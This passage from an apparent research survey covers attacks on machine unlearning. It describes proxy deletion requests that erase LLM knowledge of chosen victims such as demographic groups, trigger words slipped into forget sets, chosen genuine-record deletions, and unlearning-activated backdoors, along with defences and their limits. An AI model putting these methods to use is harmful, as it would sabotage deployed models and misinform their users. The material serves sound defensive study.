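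| Qwen | Medical | NPO | 0.358 | 0.085 | 0.080 |
| Qwen | Demographic | GA | 0.276 | 0.063 | 0.054 |
| Qwen | Demographic | NPO | 0.273 | 0.055 | 0.059 |

The mean drop for victims was 0.331, compared with 0.052 for random requests of the same size. The attack did about ten times as much harm as a random request on LLaMA and four times as much on Qwen. Unrelated entities dropped by 0.082 on average, so the attack mainly harmed the victims.

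In all eight medical and demographic settings, the victims' scores fell more than those of the proxies, the entities the operator was trying to remove. On Qwen's medical terms under GA, for example, the victims' score fell by 0.242 and the proxies' by 0.110. This may be because, in the linear model, the effects of several proxies can add up on a victim that overlaps with all of them. On LLaMA, the drop for demographic groups did grow with the number of proxies, from 0.117 with one per victim to 0.417 with 16. On Qwen, the drop hardly changed, staying between 0.117 and 0.133 from eight proxies per victim onward.

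Li and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison with random requests. They matched the requests by size, not by how much the model forgot. Proxies chosen for one victim probably overlap with one another, so their updates may reinforce each other, while updates for random entities partly cancel. A better control would use entities that overlap with one another but not with the victim.

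The averages also cover only victims for which the search found enough proxies. Among 10,000 permitted entities, it found at least one proxy for 63 demographic groups and 273 medical terms. Among 100,000, it found at least one for 86 groups and 1,069 terms. An attacker targeting a particular victim may find no suitable proxy.

The attack looks less selective in one setting when judged by a second measure, the average negative log-likelihood per word piece of each model's own original answers. This number rises as the model assigns those answers less probability. After the general-facts attack with GA on LLaMA, it was 30.7 for unrelated entities, while guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 128,000 word pieces would give about 11.8. A few completely broken answers could account for much of the 30.7 average, but the damage had clearly spread beyond the victims.

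Longer unlearning lowers the scores of both the victims and the proxies further. In a separate test on LLaMA and demographic groups, one pass of GA over the forget set lowered the victims' score by 0.066 and the proxies' by 0.033. Eight passes lowered them by 0.855 and 0.800. An operator who checks after one pass will find that the removal has barely worked, and will also complete the attack by continuing until it does.

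### Transfer to a model the attacker cannot read

For the black-box test, Li and colleagues used a smaller or larger Qwen-2.5 model as a surrogate to choose proxies, then requested the removal of those proxies from Qwen-2.5-7B. The number in each surrogate's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Victims | Method | Full access | 14B surrogate | 3B surrogate | Random proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
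| General | GA | 0.145 | 0.160 | 0.132 | 0.043 |
| General | NPO | 0.155 | 0.148 | 0.139 | 0.055 |
| Medical | GA | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.168 | 0.072 |
| Medical | NPO | 0.358 | 0.288 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| Demographic | GA | 0.276 | 0.243 | 0.096 | 0.063 |
| Demographic | NPO | 0.273 | 0.232 | 0.112 | 0.055 |

The 14B surrogate worked almost as well as full access and did slightly better in two settings. The 3B surrogate was much less reliable, with drops of 0.090 to 0.168, compared with 0.145 to 0.358 for full access. Random requests account for much of the 3B surrogate's drops. After subtracting the random drops, the 14B surrogate kept nearly nine tenths of the full-access effect on average, and the 3B surrogate about a third.

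In the worst case, medical terms under NPO, the 3B surrogate's drop of 0.090 was almost the same as the random drop of 0.085. The claim that even a weak surrogate succeeds in every domain is therefore too strong. Besides poor proxies, weak unlearning by the operator may have contributed to this result, because the proxies' own score fell by just 0.085 in that test.

Li and colleagues conclude that transfer improves with the quality of the surrogate, but two surrogates are too few to establish this. Both also belong to the target's model family and were probably trained on much the same text, so these results don't show whether proxies chosen on a Qwen model would damage a LLaMA model.

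Chen and colleagues tested transfer for a different attack, on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The attacker looks for deletions that make the model give a wrong answer and a convincing argument for it. In one example, the model's task was to classify a sentence as positive or negative. After the attack, it gave the wrong answer and quoted favourable words from the sentence to support it. They used a second language model to check whether the reasoning matched the answer, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was wrong and the reasoning coherent.

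In the black-box test, the attacker used tweets and a surrogate model to build requests against a target model trained on film reviews. Requests built on OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B scored 0.85 on Skywork-OR1-7B, and requests built on Skywork-OR1-7B scored 0.94 on OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B. Each score is a success rate divided by the highest rate in the comparison, so 0.94 does not mean that 94% of attempts succeeded.

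Both models are also linked to Qwen, although their names don't show it. NVIDIA's model description, *OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B*, states that the 1.5B version comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the Skywork-OR1 models come from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, whose 7B member is a Qwen derivative. Chen and colleagues also compared a LLaMA-based model but quote no transfer figures for it. Their quoted results therefore support transfer across datasets and sizes more than across model families.

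### Knowledge about demographic groups

In Li and colleagues' study, scores fell most for demographic groups on LLaMA, from an average of 0.850 to 0.281 under GA. When asked what "women" referred to, the attacked model described a psychological thriller film. It answered a question about the Hualapai people, an indigenous people of Arizona, with only punctuation, and it wrongly tied Islam to the Baha'i faith. The researchers picked these single answers as illustrations, but the averages show that such failures were common among the victims. Many of the wrong answers were fluent, so a user who did not know the facts might believe them.

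This harm differs in kind from the gap in error rates that AEOD measures. Li and colleagues tested the answers a model gives users about a group. If a model forgot the facts about men and women equally, there would be no gap between the two, but its answers would still misinform everyone who asked. A model could also lose its definition of "women" and still predict men's and women's exam results equally well.

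The results show that an attacker can make a model give false or meaningless answers about a chosen group, which matters if the model writes school materials or answers health questions. The study does not show that the attack makes a model treat one group worse than another. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same questions about pairs of groups and compare the losses, then have the model make decisions about members of each group.

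### Collateral forgetting without an attacker

An honest request can do the same kind of damage if its subject overlaps with something important. Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested how far the effects of ordinary unlearning spread in the same two models in *PreUnlearn*. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, covering ten subject areas, and unlearned each set separately. They measured the effects by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With GA on LLaMA, average perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on other passages in the same subject area and 2.4-fold on passages in the remaining areas.

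The loss of usable knowledge was smaller. On multiple-choice questions about the passages, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points for the forgotten texts, 3.6 for texts in the same subject area and 2.9 for the others. NPO and a third method also raised perplexity much less than GA did, with increases of at most 65% on the forgotten passages.

Su and colleagues found that damage decreases as content becomes less related in meaning to what was forgotten, whereas Li and colleagues' proxies often had no obvious connection to their victims. These findings are compatible because average damage across a subject area can be low even if a few of its entities overlap strongly with the forgotten one, and Li and colleagues' attacker searches for those entities.

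Operators can partly predict the damage before they unlearn anything. Su and colleagues trained a predictor on features of the texts, such as the distance between the forget set and the texts at risk. For GA on LLaMA, it explained about 82% of the variation in collateral damage on subject areas missing from its training data. An attacker might use a similar predictor to find harmful requests, but would first need results from many unlearning runs, perhaps on a surrogate model.

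Standard tests can miss such losses. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write harmless questions that an unlearned model would fail. The unlearned models' answers got the lowest possible quality score on 98.7% of the resulting questions on broader topics, although the original model could answer them. This is weak evidence of how common the failures are, because the researchers kept only the questions that had produced the worst answers during the search. The figure was 75.2% for questions written around keywords from the forget set, which is better evidence because that part of the search did not use the unlearned model's answers.

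### Detecting and repairing the damage

Li and colleagues propose a defence called Superposition-Aware Unlearning Protection (SAUP). The operator keeps a list of entities to protect and measures their overlap with every incoming request, using the same method as the attacker. The operator then carries out the request as usual and briefly retrains the model on the protected entities at risk.

The difficulty is that relearning a victim can also bring back the proxies. SAUP keeps applying GA to the proxies during the repair, adds a penalty that pushes their representations away from the victims', and includes some unrelated entities to keep the rest of the model stable. It also adjusts the gradient. If $g_V$ is the gradient of the loss on the victims and $g_U$ the gradient of the loss on the proxies, SAUP replaces $g_V$ with

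$$g_V - \max\left(0, \frac{g_V \cdot g_U}{\lVert g_U \rVert^2}\right) g_U$$

For example, if $g_V = (1, 1)$ and $g_U = (1, 0)$, the repair uses only $(0, 1)$, the part of $g_V$ that does not also help the model relearn the proxies. The next table shows scores averaged over the three domains and both unlearning methods.

| Model | Entities | Before the attack | After the attack | After the repair |
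|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Victims | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA | Proxies | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA | Unrelated | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen | Victims | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Qwen | Proxies | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | Unrelated | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The repair recovered about 85% of the victims' loss on LLaMA and two thirds on Qwen. But on LLaMA it also undid about 40% of the removal that the user had asked for, and more than half in the worst setting, general facts under NPO. That is a serious drawback if an honest user asked for the deletion for privacy reasons. This effect seems negligible on Qwen, mainly because the model had not forgotten the proxies very well to begin with.

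A simpler defence is to question the model after unlearning and repair whatever it now gets wrong. Li and colleagues report that asking for definitions missed 25% to 35% of the entities that SAUP had marked as vulnerable. But SAUP marks entities for their overlap, not for proven damage, so some of the missed ones may have been undamaged. A more useful comparison is between the repairs on LLaMA under NPO. For medical terms, SAUP was slightly worse at restoring the victims (a score of 0.785, against 0.805 for the simpler method) but better at keeping the proxies forgotten (0.620, against 0.702).

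Li and colleagues tested SAUP only against proxies chosen with the defence's own overlap measure. An attacker who knew the 0.9 threshold could look for proxies just below it. The defence also repairs only what is on the operator's list, and repairs can cause new losses. When Ko and colleagues retrained unlearned models on the knowledge they had lost, gaps appeared elsewhere.

### Turning common words into triggers

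If users supply the text to be forgotten, an attacker can damage a language model without measuring any overlap. In *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) add everyday words such as "please" and "then" to the forget set. One of their templates puts "Can you please explain" before the original question. An unlearning method like GA acts on every word, not only those that carry the unwanted knowledge. The model learns to associate the added words with forgetting, and later fails when an ordinary user includes "please" in a prompt.

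The researchers changed about a third of the texts, and the added words made up 2.1% of the forget set. They tested the attack on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, with a tenth of the data to be forgotten. The scores below measure, from 0 to 1, how much of the correct answer the model reproduced when questions about other topics contained the added words. "I don't know" training teaches the model to answer questions about the forget set with "I don't know".

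| Model | Unlearning method | Ordinary request | Attack | Attack with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | GA with retain-set descent | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.684 |
| LLaMA | NPO | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.734 |
| LLaMA | "I don't know" training | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.596 |
| Mistral | GA with retain-set descent | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.216 |
| Mistral | NPO | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.198 |
| Mistral | "I don't know" training | 0.437 | 0.192 | 0.373 |

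On questions without the added words, the attacked models did about as well as models that had processed an ordinary deletion request, so a standard test could easily miss the problem. The attack also needs no surrogate model. The same templates damaged two model families under three unlearning methods, which is stronger evidence of a general weakness than the transfer tests within the Qwen family.

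The defence in the last column adds examples that place a question from the forget set before an ordinary question, and trains the model to answer the ordinary one correctly. It worked well on LLaMA but only partly on Mistral. It can also weaken the forgetting. With retain-set descent on LLaMA, the model's score on the forget set rose from 0.008 to 0.199. Removing texts with unusually high loss, a common check for poisoned data, did little to stop the attack.

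*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that users should name only the entity they want removed and leave the operator to find the relevant knowledge. This would prevent an attacker from slipping extra words into the forget set, but it would not stop Li and colleagues' attack, which requires the attacker to submit only names.

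## Attacks that can only choose among genuine records

An operator can keep all its training data, find the stored record closest to each submitted one, and delete the stored version. An attacker then gains nothing by altering records and can only choose which genuine ones to have deleted. The selection attacks on single labels, confidence and fairness often succeeded under this constraint. Lowering a model's overall accuracy is harder, because the model can usually learn the same information from similar records that remain.

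Deleting genuine records can harm a model by removing what it learned from them, or through an approximate update that disturbs what it learned from the remaining records. Exact retraining removes the second risk because it has no update step for an attacker to exploit.

### Ten genuine images under gradient ascent

Huang and colleagues tested selection by brute force. For each forget-set size, they drew 3,000 random sets of CIFAR-10 training images, unlearned each set with GA and measured the error on the retain set. With ten images, an ordinary set left an error of 3.8% and the worst set left 30.9%. This difference of 27 percentage points is much smaller than the effect of ten altered images, which reduced accuracy by 91 points on average, but the requests for unaltered images would all pass a perfect membership check.

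Huang and colleagues' search was crude because it covered a tiny fraction of the roughly $2.7 \times 10^{40}$ ways to choose ten images from 50,000 and did not use gradients to guide the choice. An attacker with the model's weights could probably find a more damaging set. The result also implies that if honest users' records were a random sample, about one request in 3,000 would do this much damage by accident.

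Under GA, the attack worked only when the forget set was small, probably because the gradients are averaged. Averaging may also explain why large requests transfer weakly.

Exact unlearning showed the opposite pattern. Huang and colleagues drew 500 random forget sets of each size and found that the model became slightly more vulnerable as the sets grew, which they attribute to more data being missing. They plot this result but give no numbers in the text. Drawing 500 random sets is a weak way to search for harmful ones, so the small effect does not rule out sets that do much more harm.

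### Separating the update from the missing records

Deleting the same records both by retraining and by an approximate method shows how much of the harm comes from the update. Jasiorski and colleagues did this with a small network trained on about 42,000 MNIST digits. They deleted either 25 images of the digit 7 or the 25 images with the worst raw scores. An attacker could find the latter from the model's outputs, without optimisation. The table gives test accuracy in percent, which was 99.02 before any deletion. The figures for the approximate methods are means over five runs.

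| Unlearning method | 25 images of one digit | 25 images with the worst scores |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 98.87 | 98.72 |
| Fisher forgetting | 84.28 | 82.37 |
| Influence unlearning | 90.89 | 10.89 |

Under influence unlearning, a form of the second-order update, the choice of deleted images made a difference of 80 points, compared with about 2 under Fisher forgetting and 0.15 under retraining. This fits how the methods work, because only influence unlearning uses the deleted images' gradients, which tend to be large when the model handles an image badly.

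The influence results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Both approximate methods did noticeable harm even when the request was ordinary, and both are sensitive to their settings. When Jasiorski and colleagues used influence unlearning to delete a random 5% of CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 16% to 88% across settings. An attacker may therefore be adding to problems that a badly tuned method already has.

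Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide a cleaner comparison in *Challenging Forgets*, although they were not trying to lower accuracy. They searched CIFAR-10 for the records whose influence is hardest to erase. A ResNet-18 retrained without the hardest tenth of the data still classified every deleted image correctly, so it must have learned the same things from the remaining images. Its test accuracy was 94.66%, slightly higher than the 94.38% reached after retraining without a random tenth.

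The same kind of request did serious damage under two approximate methods that give the deleted images new labels and train on them. Test accuracy fell to 75.41% under boundary expanding and 72.07% under boundary shrinking, compared with 91.79% and 87.45% for random deletions. Fan and colleagues suggest that relabelling changes a model most when the images are typical. These records contributed almost nothing to the model, and the harm came entirely from the update.

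### Seeing earlier updates and knowing the whole dataset

Even under retraining, some choices of records do more harm than others. Cianfarani and Cohen study how much a requester's knowledge affects this harm by comparing the best possible requesters of different types. They measure harm as the model's error after $k$ deletions minus its initial error.

Adaptive requesters, unlike nonadaptive ones, can respond to each update. An individual requester ranks records by a score that depends only on the record itself and the models seen so far, while a collective requester can use the whole training set.

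Their most general theorem is that, under retraining, seeing the models released along the way does not help the best collective requester. The final model depends only on which records are gone, so someone who knows all the data can work out the most harmful set in advance. This holds for any learning task and any measure of performance. The theorem covers damage to the model but not privacy. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that under perfect retraining, a few people who delete their records one by one can expose other people's data.

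To compare the other types, Cianfarani and Cohen use a simple world in which the population consists of several groups. Everyone in a group has the same label, 0 or 1, and the labels of different groups are unrelated. The best model memorises the label of every group in its training data and guesses for the others. If group $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the population, the error is

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \text{ missing}} p_i$$

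Deleting some of a group's records has no effect as long as one remains, so the requester has to choose which groups to remove entirely with at most $k$ deletions. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. A group's value is its share of the population, and its weight is its number of training records. A collective requester knows the weights, but an individual requester knows only the probability of each possible weight.

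An example with two groups shows the advantage of knowing the data. Each group makes up half the population, and the training set has $N$ records on average. The number of records from each group is random with mean $N/2$, which is also the budget. When $N$ is large, each group has about an even chance of fitting within the budget, but the two together almost never fit.

| Groups that fit the budget | Probability | Chance of removing one if sizes are known | Chance if the requester must guess |
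|---|---|---|---|
| Either one | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Only one | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Removing a group raises the error to 1/4 because the model must then guess for half the population. The collective requester succeeds three quarters of the time, for an expected harm of 3/16, and the individual requester succeeds half the time, for 1/8. The ratio of these harms approaches 3/2 as $N$ grows, so knowing the data can raise the achievable harm by a factor of at least $3/2 - \varepsilon$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$.

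The same ratio holds if both requesters can see the updates. Each deletion from a group leaves fewer records to remove, so an individual requester who has started deleting from one group has no reason to switch to the other. Cianfarani and Cohen do not give an upper limit on the ratio, which could be larger in other settings. Their example also needs a budget of about half the training data.

Updates can help an individual requester when there are more groups. After removing one group completely, the requester knows how much of the budget is left and can choose the next group accordingly. A computer search over three-group cases found an advantage of about 6.4%. The printed shares of the three groups (0.41, 0.42 and 0.18) add up to 1.01, so one is probably a misprint.

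### Ranking records by their Shapley value

Finding the most harmful set of images for a real network would mean retraining on an impossible number of subsets. Cianfarani and Cohen instead rank records by their data Shapley value, a measure of how much each record contributes to accuracy. If $h(S)$ is the test accuracy of a model trained on the records in $S$, the value of record $j$ in a dataset $D$ of $n$ records is

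$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{h(S \cup \{j\}) - h(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

This equals the average gain in accuracy from adding record $j$, taken over all possible orders of adding the records one at a time to an empty training set. The Shapley requester deletes the records with the highest values first.

This ranking can be wrong when records duplicate one another. In an example from Cianfarani and Cohen, the training set has one record from group A, which is a third of the population, and two from group B, which is the rest. Removing the A record would raise the error by 1/6, and removing both B records would raise it by 1/3. The A record always adds 1/6 to accuracy. Each B record adds 1/3 if it comes before the other B record and nothing otherwise, which also averages 1/6. All three records therefore tie, although the A record is the only one whose deletion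 alone would raise the error.

With two deletions, requesting both B records raises the error most, by 1/3. A requester who breaks the tie at random and never recalculates the records' values picks that pair a third of the time, for an expected rise of 2/9. If the requester recalculates after first deleting a B record, the other B record is no longer a duplicate and its value doubles to 1/3, so the requester deletes it next. Recalculating increases the expected rise to 5/18, closer to the maximum of 1/3.

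### Deleting 9,000 images

Cianfarani and Cohen trained ResNet-18 models on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, half the usual training set. Each requester deleted 9,000 of them in nine rounds of 1,000, and the operator retrained after each round. Exact Shapley values would have taken too much computation, so the researchers approximated them with the Shapley values of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which are easy to calculate. This classifier labels an image according to the ten images most similar to it in the network's final layer.

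Averaged over four trials, test accuracy fell to 83.2% with random deletions and to 81.6% with the fixed Shapley ranking. When the requester recalculated the ranking after each round, it fell to 62.7%.

This large benefit from recalculating is consistent with the theorem, which applies to the best possible collective requester. A Shapley ranking is a rule of thumb, and updating it corrects some of its mistakes. Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that updating helps because the ranking directly targets accuracy. Two other requesters, who ranked images by the model's loss or by how easily an attacker could tell the model had trained on them, gained almost nothing from seeing the updates.

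Interactions between records offer a fuller explanation. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that the effects of deleting several records do not simply add up, even in linear regression. If a dataset contains $c$ identical records, deleting all of them changes a prediction by

$$\frac{c(1 - h)}{1 - ch}$$

times as much as deleting one. Here $h$ is the record's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly it pulls the fitted line towards itself. With two copies and a leverage of 0.4, deleting both has six times the effect of deleting one. Effects can also cancel, so that deleting two harmful-looking records does less than deleting one of them.

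Hu and colleagues compared a fixed ranking with one recalculated after each deletion. The recalculated ranking had a larger effect in all their tests, which covered linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network. It can still fail, because a requester who makes a poor first choice cannot undo it. The tests measured changes in individual predictions, so they support the explanation for the CIFAR-10 result without proving it.

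The theorem implies that, when an operator retrains, someone who has all the training data can run the nine rounds privately on their own models and then send the 9,000 deletions as a single request. Collecting requests into batches would not stop this attack.

### Ranking records with someone else's data

An outsider rarely has the target's training set. Cianfarani and Cohen tested a requester who instead calculated each image's Shapley value as if it belonged to the 25,000 CIFAR-10 images left out of training. This requester's deletions did less harm than random ones.

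The paper calls the result odd and attributes it to noise. An image's value varies with the rest of the dataset, and the experiment used only one alternative dataset instead of averaging over many. Earlier research on Shapley values suggests that choosing deletions using a better estimate of each image's value should beat random deletion in at least some settings.

This matters for surrogate models. The alternative dataset came from the same source as the real one and was the same size, so the requester had a better substitute than most outsiders could get. But the requester cannot tell from a substitute which of the target's images have near-copies in the target's training set, and the attack in the example with groups A and B depends on knowing this. In Zhao and colleagues' transfer tests, requests built on one network often changed a chosen prediction on another, but that attacker was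 choosing from the target's actual training data. Knowing the data may therefore matter more for selection attacks than knowing the model. Cianfarani and Cohen did not test a recalculated ranking based on other data, so the fair comparison is with the fixed ranking, which itself gained only 1.6 points.

### Results under relabelling and SCRUB

Cianfarani and Cohen repeated the experiment with two approximate unlearning methods. One trains the model further on the deleted images with random labels. Its results broadly resembled those of retraining, with the recalculated Shapley ranking doing much more harm than the others.

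Under SCRUB, accuracy barely fell. It rose after the first round, probably because SCRUB includes extra training, and the fixed Shapley ranking did not appear to lower it even after 9,000 deletions. The recalculated ranking became more effective than the fixed one after about 3,000 deletions, but its effect was much weaker than under retraining.

Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that SCRUB may resist adaptive requesters better, but it may preserve accuracy by forgetting less than the request requires. SCRUB imitates the original model on the retain set, and that model learned from the deleted images. If retraining without those images lowers accuracy and SCRUB does not, SCRUB may have kept some of what the original model learned from them. SCRUB is not reliably stable either. In Fan and colleagues' tests with random deletions of a tenth of CIFAR-10, its test accuracy averaged 83.15% with a standard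 deviation of 18 points.

### The number of records an attacker needs

The next table compares these results with those of the white-box attack that uses altered images. The drops are in percentage points, relative to an ordinary or random request of the same size. The models and measures differ, so only large differences mean much.

| Request | Share of training data | Unlearning method | Accuracy drop | Measured on |
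|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 altered CIFAR-10 images | 0.02% | GA | 80 | Test set |
| 100 altered CIFAR-10 images | 0.2% | GA | 81 | Test set |
| 10 genuine CIFAR-10 images, worst of 3,000 sets | 0.02% | GA | 27 | Retain set |
| 25 genuine MNIST images with the worst scores | 0.06% | Influence | 80 | Test set |
| 9,000 genuine CIFAR-10 images, ranked once | 36% | Retraining | 1.6 | Test set |
| 9,000 genuine CIFAR-10 images, ranked each round | 36% | Retraining | 20.5 | Test set |

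Against retraining, the attack with unaltered images did about a quarter of the damage of the attack with altered images, even though it deleted 90 to 900 times as many. On MNIST, deleting 25 unaltered images was enough to ruin a model under one approximate update, so the unlearning method can matter more than whether the records are genuine.

The damage from large deletions also depends on how much the model needs the missing data. Jasiorski and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on other images, and retraining it without a random 30% of CIFAR-10 barely changed its accuracy. Cianfarani and Cohen used a smaller network with only 25,000 training images, and removing a random 36% of them lowered its accuracy by more than 4 points.

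Few attackers could send such a request. The requester in the experiment could pick any of the 25,000 images, so a real attacker would need the right to delete whichever records the ranking selected. Someone who owned exactly 9,000 images and deleted them all would not be choosing among them. An organised group is closer to the experiment's requester, and Cianfarani and Cohen compare such requests to "data strikes", in which users withhold their data to pressure a company. But even a large group would have to know the other contributors' records to calculate the ranking.

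## Checking requests and limiting their damage

An operator can first try to stop an attack when the request arrives, by checking whether the submitted data was in the training set.

### Verifying that the data was in the training set

The strictest check accepts only exact copies of training images. For each image, the operator stores a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if a single pixel changes, and rejects any submission whose hash is not on the list. Jasiorski and colleagues mention hash checking as a safeguard against requests to delete data that the model never used. It takes little storage and blocks every altered image. But honest users may no longer have the exact file they contributed, because saving a picture as a JPEG can discard information even at the highest quality setting.

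Huang and colleagues tested six looser checks that allow for such differences. Four use image hashes (average, perceptual, difference and wavelet hashing), which change only slightly when the image changes slightly. The fifth, LPIPS, compares features that a neural network extracts from the images. The sixth measures the distance between pixel values, so the operator has to keep the images themselves. In each case, the operator rejects a submission that is too far from every stored record.

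The test used 100 CIFAR images. For honest requests, the researchers re-saved the images as JPEGs at several quality settings. For malicious ones, they ran their attack twice, once without restrictions and once with a limit on the total size of each alteration.

They scored the checks by AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of malicious images caught against the share of honest images wrongly rejected as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random malicious image is further from the stored originals than a random honest one. A perfect check scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Two invented examples with three images of each kind show how it works:

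| Distances of honest copies | Distances of malicious images | Pairs in which the malicious image is further away | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | 2, 5, 9 | 7 of 9 | 0.78 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.5, 2, 2.5 | 2 of 9 | 0.22 |

Most of the checks scored above 0.7 against unrestricted alterations. Scores often fell well below 0.5 against smaller alterations, because the JPEG copies differed more from the originals than the malicious images did. LPIPS was highly effective against unrestricted alterations but was the weakest check against smaller ones. An attacker can avoid detection by limiting the alterations, which made the attack only slightly less damaging.

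A score far below 0.5 still contains information. An operator could flag images that are very close but not identical to an original, but an attacker could respond by altering the images as much as JPEG compression does. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

### Unlearning the stored original

Huang and colleagues also propose finding the stored record closest to the submission and unlearning that record instead, so the altered pixels never enter the gradient calculation. In the one-weight model, an attacker who submits (0.5, 1.1) would only cause the deletion of (1, 1.1), and the retained loss would rise to 0.045 instead of 0.125.

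The main drawback is that the operator must keep all the training data, and storing personal records for longer creates its own privacy risk. The operator also needs to know who contributed each record. Otherwise, an attacker could submit a picture that resembles someone else's and have that person's record deleted.

The method does not cover correction requests, which ask the operator to use the new content. Qian and colleagues delivered their altered images through such requests. An operator could delete the original and decline the replacement, but would lose the corrected record. The method also doesn't work in federated learning, where the server never receives the clients' records and has no originals to look up. *From Anchors to Supervision* proposes the closest equivalent for language models, the entity-only request.

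Selection attacks pass through unchanged, since the stored originals are exactly what the attacker wants deleted.

### Testing the updated model before release

An operator can also keep the old model in service until the new one passes a set of tests. The attack studies below measured the damage but did not test a release check, so the pairings of attacks with tests are inferences.

| Test | Attack it should expose | Damage in the published experiment |
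|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Altered images under GA | About 80 points of test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Accuracy by class | Aeroplane images pushed towards the decision boundary | 52 points on aeroplanes, under 6 overall |
| Error rates by group | Altered student records | AEOD up from 0.11 to an estimated 0.32 |
| Calibration | Deletions chosen to distort confidence | ECE up from 0.10 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10 |

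Each test needs labelled data, and the narrower tests need a lot of it. If a model is right 80% of the time, an accuracy estimate from 1,000 examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1000}$, or about 1.3 percentage points. With 50 examples, the standard error is 5.7 points, which could hide a serious loss in a small group. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If each of 100 classes has a 5% chance of failing by luck, about five will fail even after a harmless deletion.

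The operator should compare the new model with one that has processed a random request of the same size. It should also compare the new model with the original, because an attacker who sends many small requests could otherwise keep the loss from each request below the threshold while the total grows.

*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) measures over-unlearning more specifically, near the boundary of the forgotten data. The pushing attack places its images there, so this measure might expose the attack earlier than a class average would. The paper also proposes an unlearning objective that reduces over-unlearning without retained data, which would suit operators who no longer have that data.

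Averages usually miss an attack on one person or image. Backdoors are also hard to find without knowing the trigger. The 2026 backdoor by Zhao and colleagues was dormant before unlearning and active afterwards on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a ten-class dataset. An operator could test a list of important cases, much as the defence in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* protects a list of entities, but the attacker may choose a target that isn't on it.

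### Removing suspicious replacements

Some defences change what happens during or after the update. Qian and colleagues propose searching for replacement records that behave unlike the rest of their class and removing those records' influence, instead of rejecting requests.

Their reasoning starts from what the attack has to achieve. To make the model call a bird a dog, the altered dog pictures must together push the weights in the direction that training on the bird with the label "dog" would. If $x_s$ is the target image, $y_s$ the attacker's label and $\tilde{x}_p$ one of $P$ altered images, this means

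$$\nabla \ell(x_s, y_s; \theta_F) \approx \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p} \nabla \ell(\tilde{x}_p, y_p; \theta_F)$$

The altered images should therefore have unusual gradients for their class. After carrying out the request, the operator calculates a gradient for every record and finds the medoids of each class, which are the records that best represent those around them. The operator treats a medoid isolated from the rest of its class as suspicious and unlearns it. Finding the best medoids is NP-hard, so the researchers use a faster randomised search.

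The table shows the results in percent. The SISA tests used CIFAR-10, and the others used Dogfish.

| Unlearning method | Training data altered | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Test accuracy, undefended | Test accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | 4% | 52.5 | 0 | 62.9 | 74.2 |
| SISA | 10% | 97.5 | 2.5 | 61.2 | 71.1 |
| First-order | 4% | 65.0 | 0 | 88.6 | 82.7 |
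| First-order | 8% | 97.5 | 0 | 77.2 | 81.5 |
| Unrolling SGD | 4% | 62.5 | 0 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| Unrolling SGD | 10% | 100 | 0 | 74.9 | 82.6 |

The defence stopped nearly every attack, but it did not always preserve accuracy, contrary to Qian and colleagues' claim. With the first-order method and unrolling SGD, it lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the attacker had altered 4% of the data. It improved accuracy only when the attack had already done visible damage. The attack success rates vary in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 attempts per setting. If so, a setting with no successes could still have a true success rate as high as 7%.

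In the SISA tests, the researchers applied the defence only to the three shards they had attacked, whereas a real operator would have to run it on all five. The results also cover only malicious requests, so they do not show how many honest corrections the defence would discard. If the attacker submits only deletions, the defence has little to check, because no replacement records remain in the training set.

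### Shrinking large updates in federated learning

*FedMUA* reports a success rate of about 80% for its attack on federated learning when malicious requests covered 0.3% of the data. The attacker did not know the global model's architecture or weights. In the main tests, two malicious clients tried to make the global model misclassify chosen examples belonging to other clients. When the clients held similar data, the success rate ranged from 75% to 95% across three datasets, two unlearning methods and four ways for the server to combine the clients' updates. Unlearning without an attack caused the model to misclassify at most 15% of the targets.

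Three of the four ways of combining updates were designed to resist malicious clients, but they gave little protection against this attack. Overall accuracy changed by less than one point on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not expose it. The attack was less effective on credit records, where its success rate averaged 55%, and when the clients held different kinds of data, where the rate ranged from 45% to 90%.

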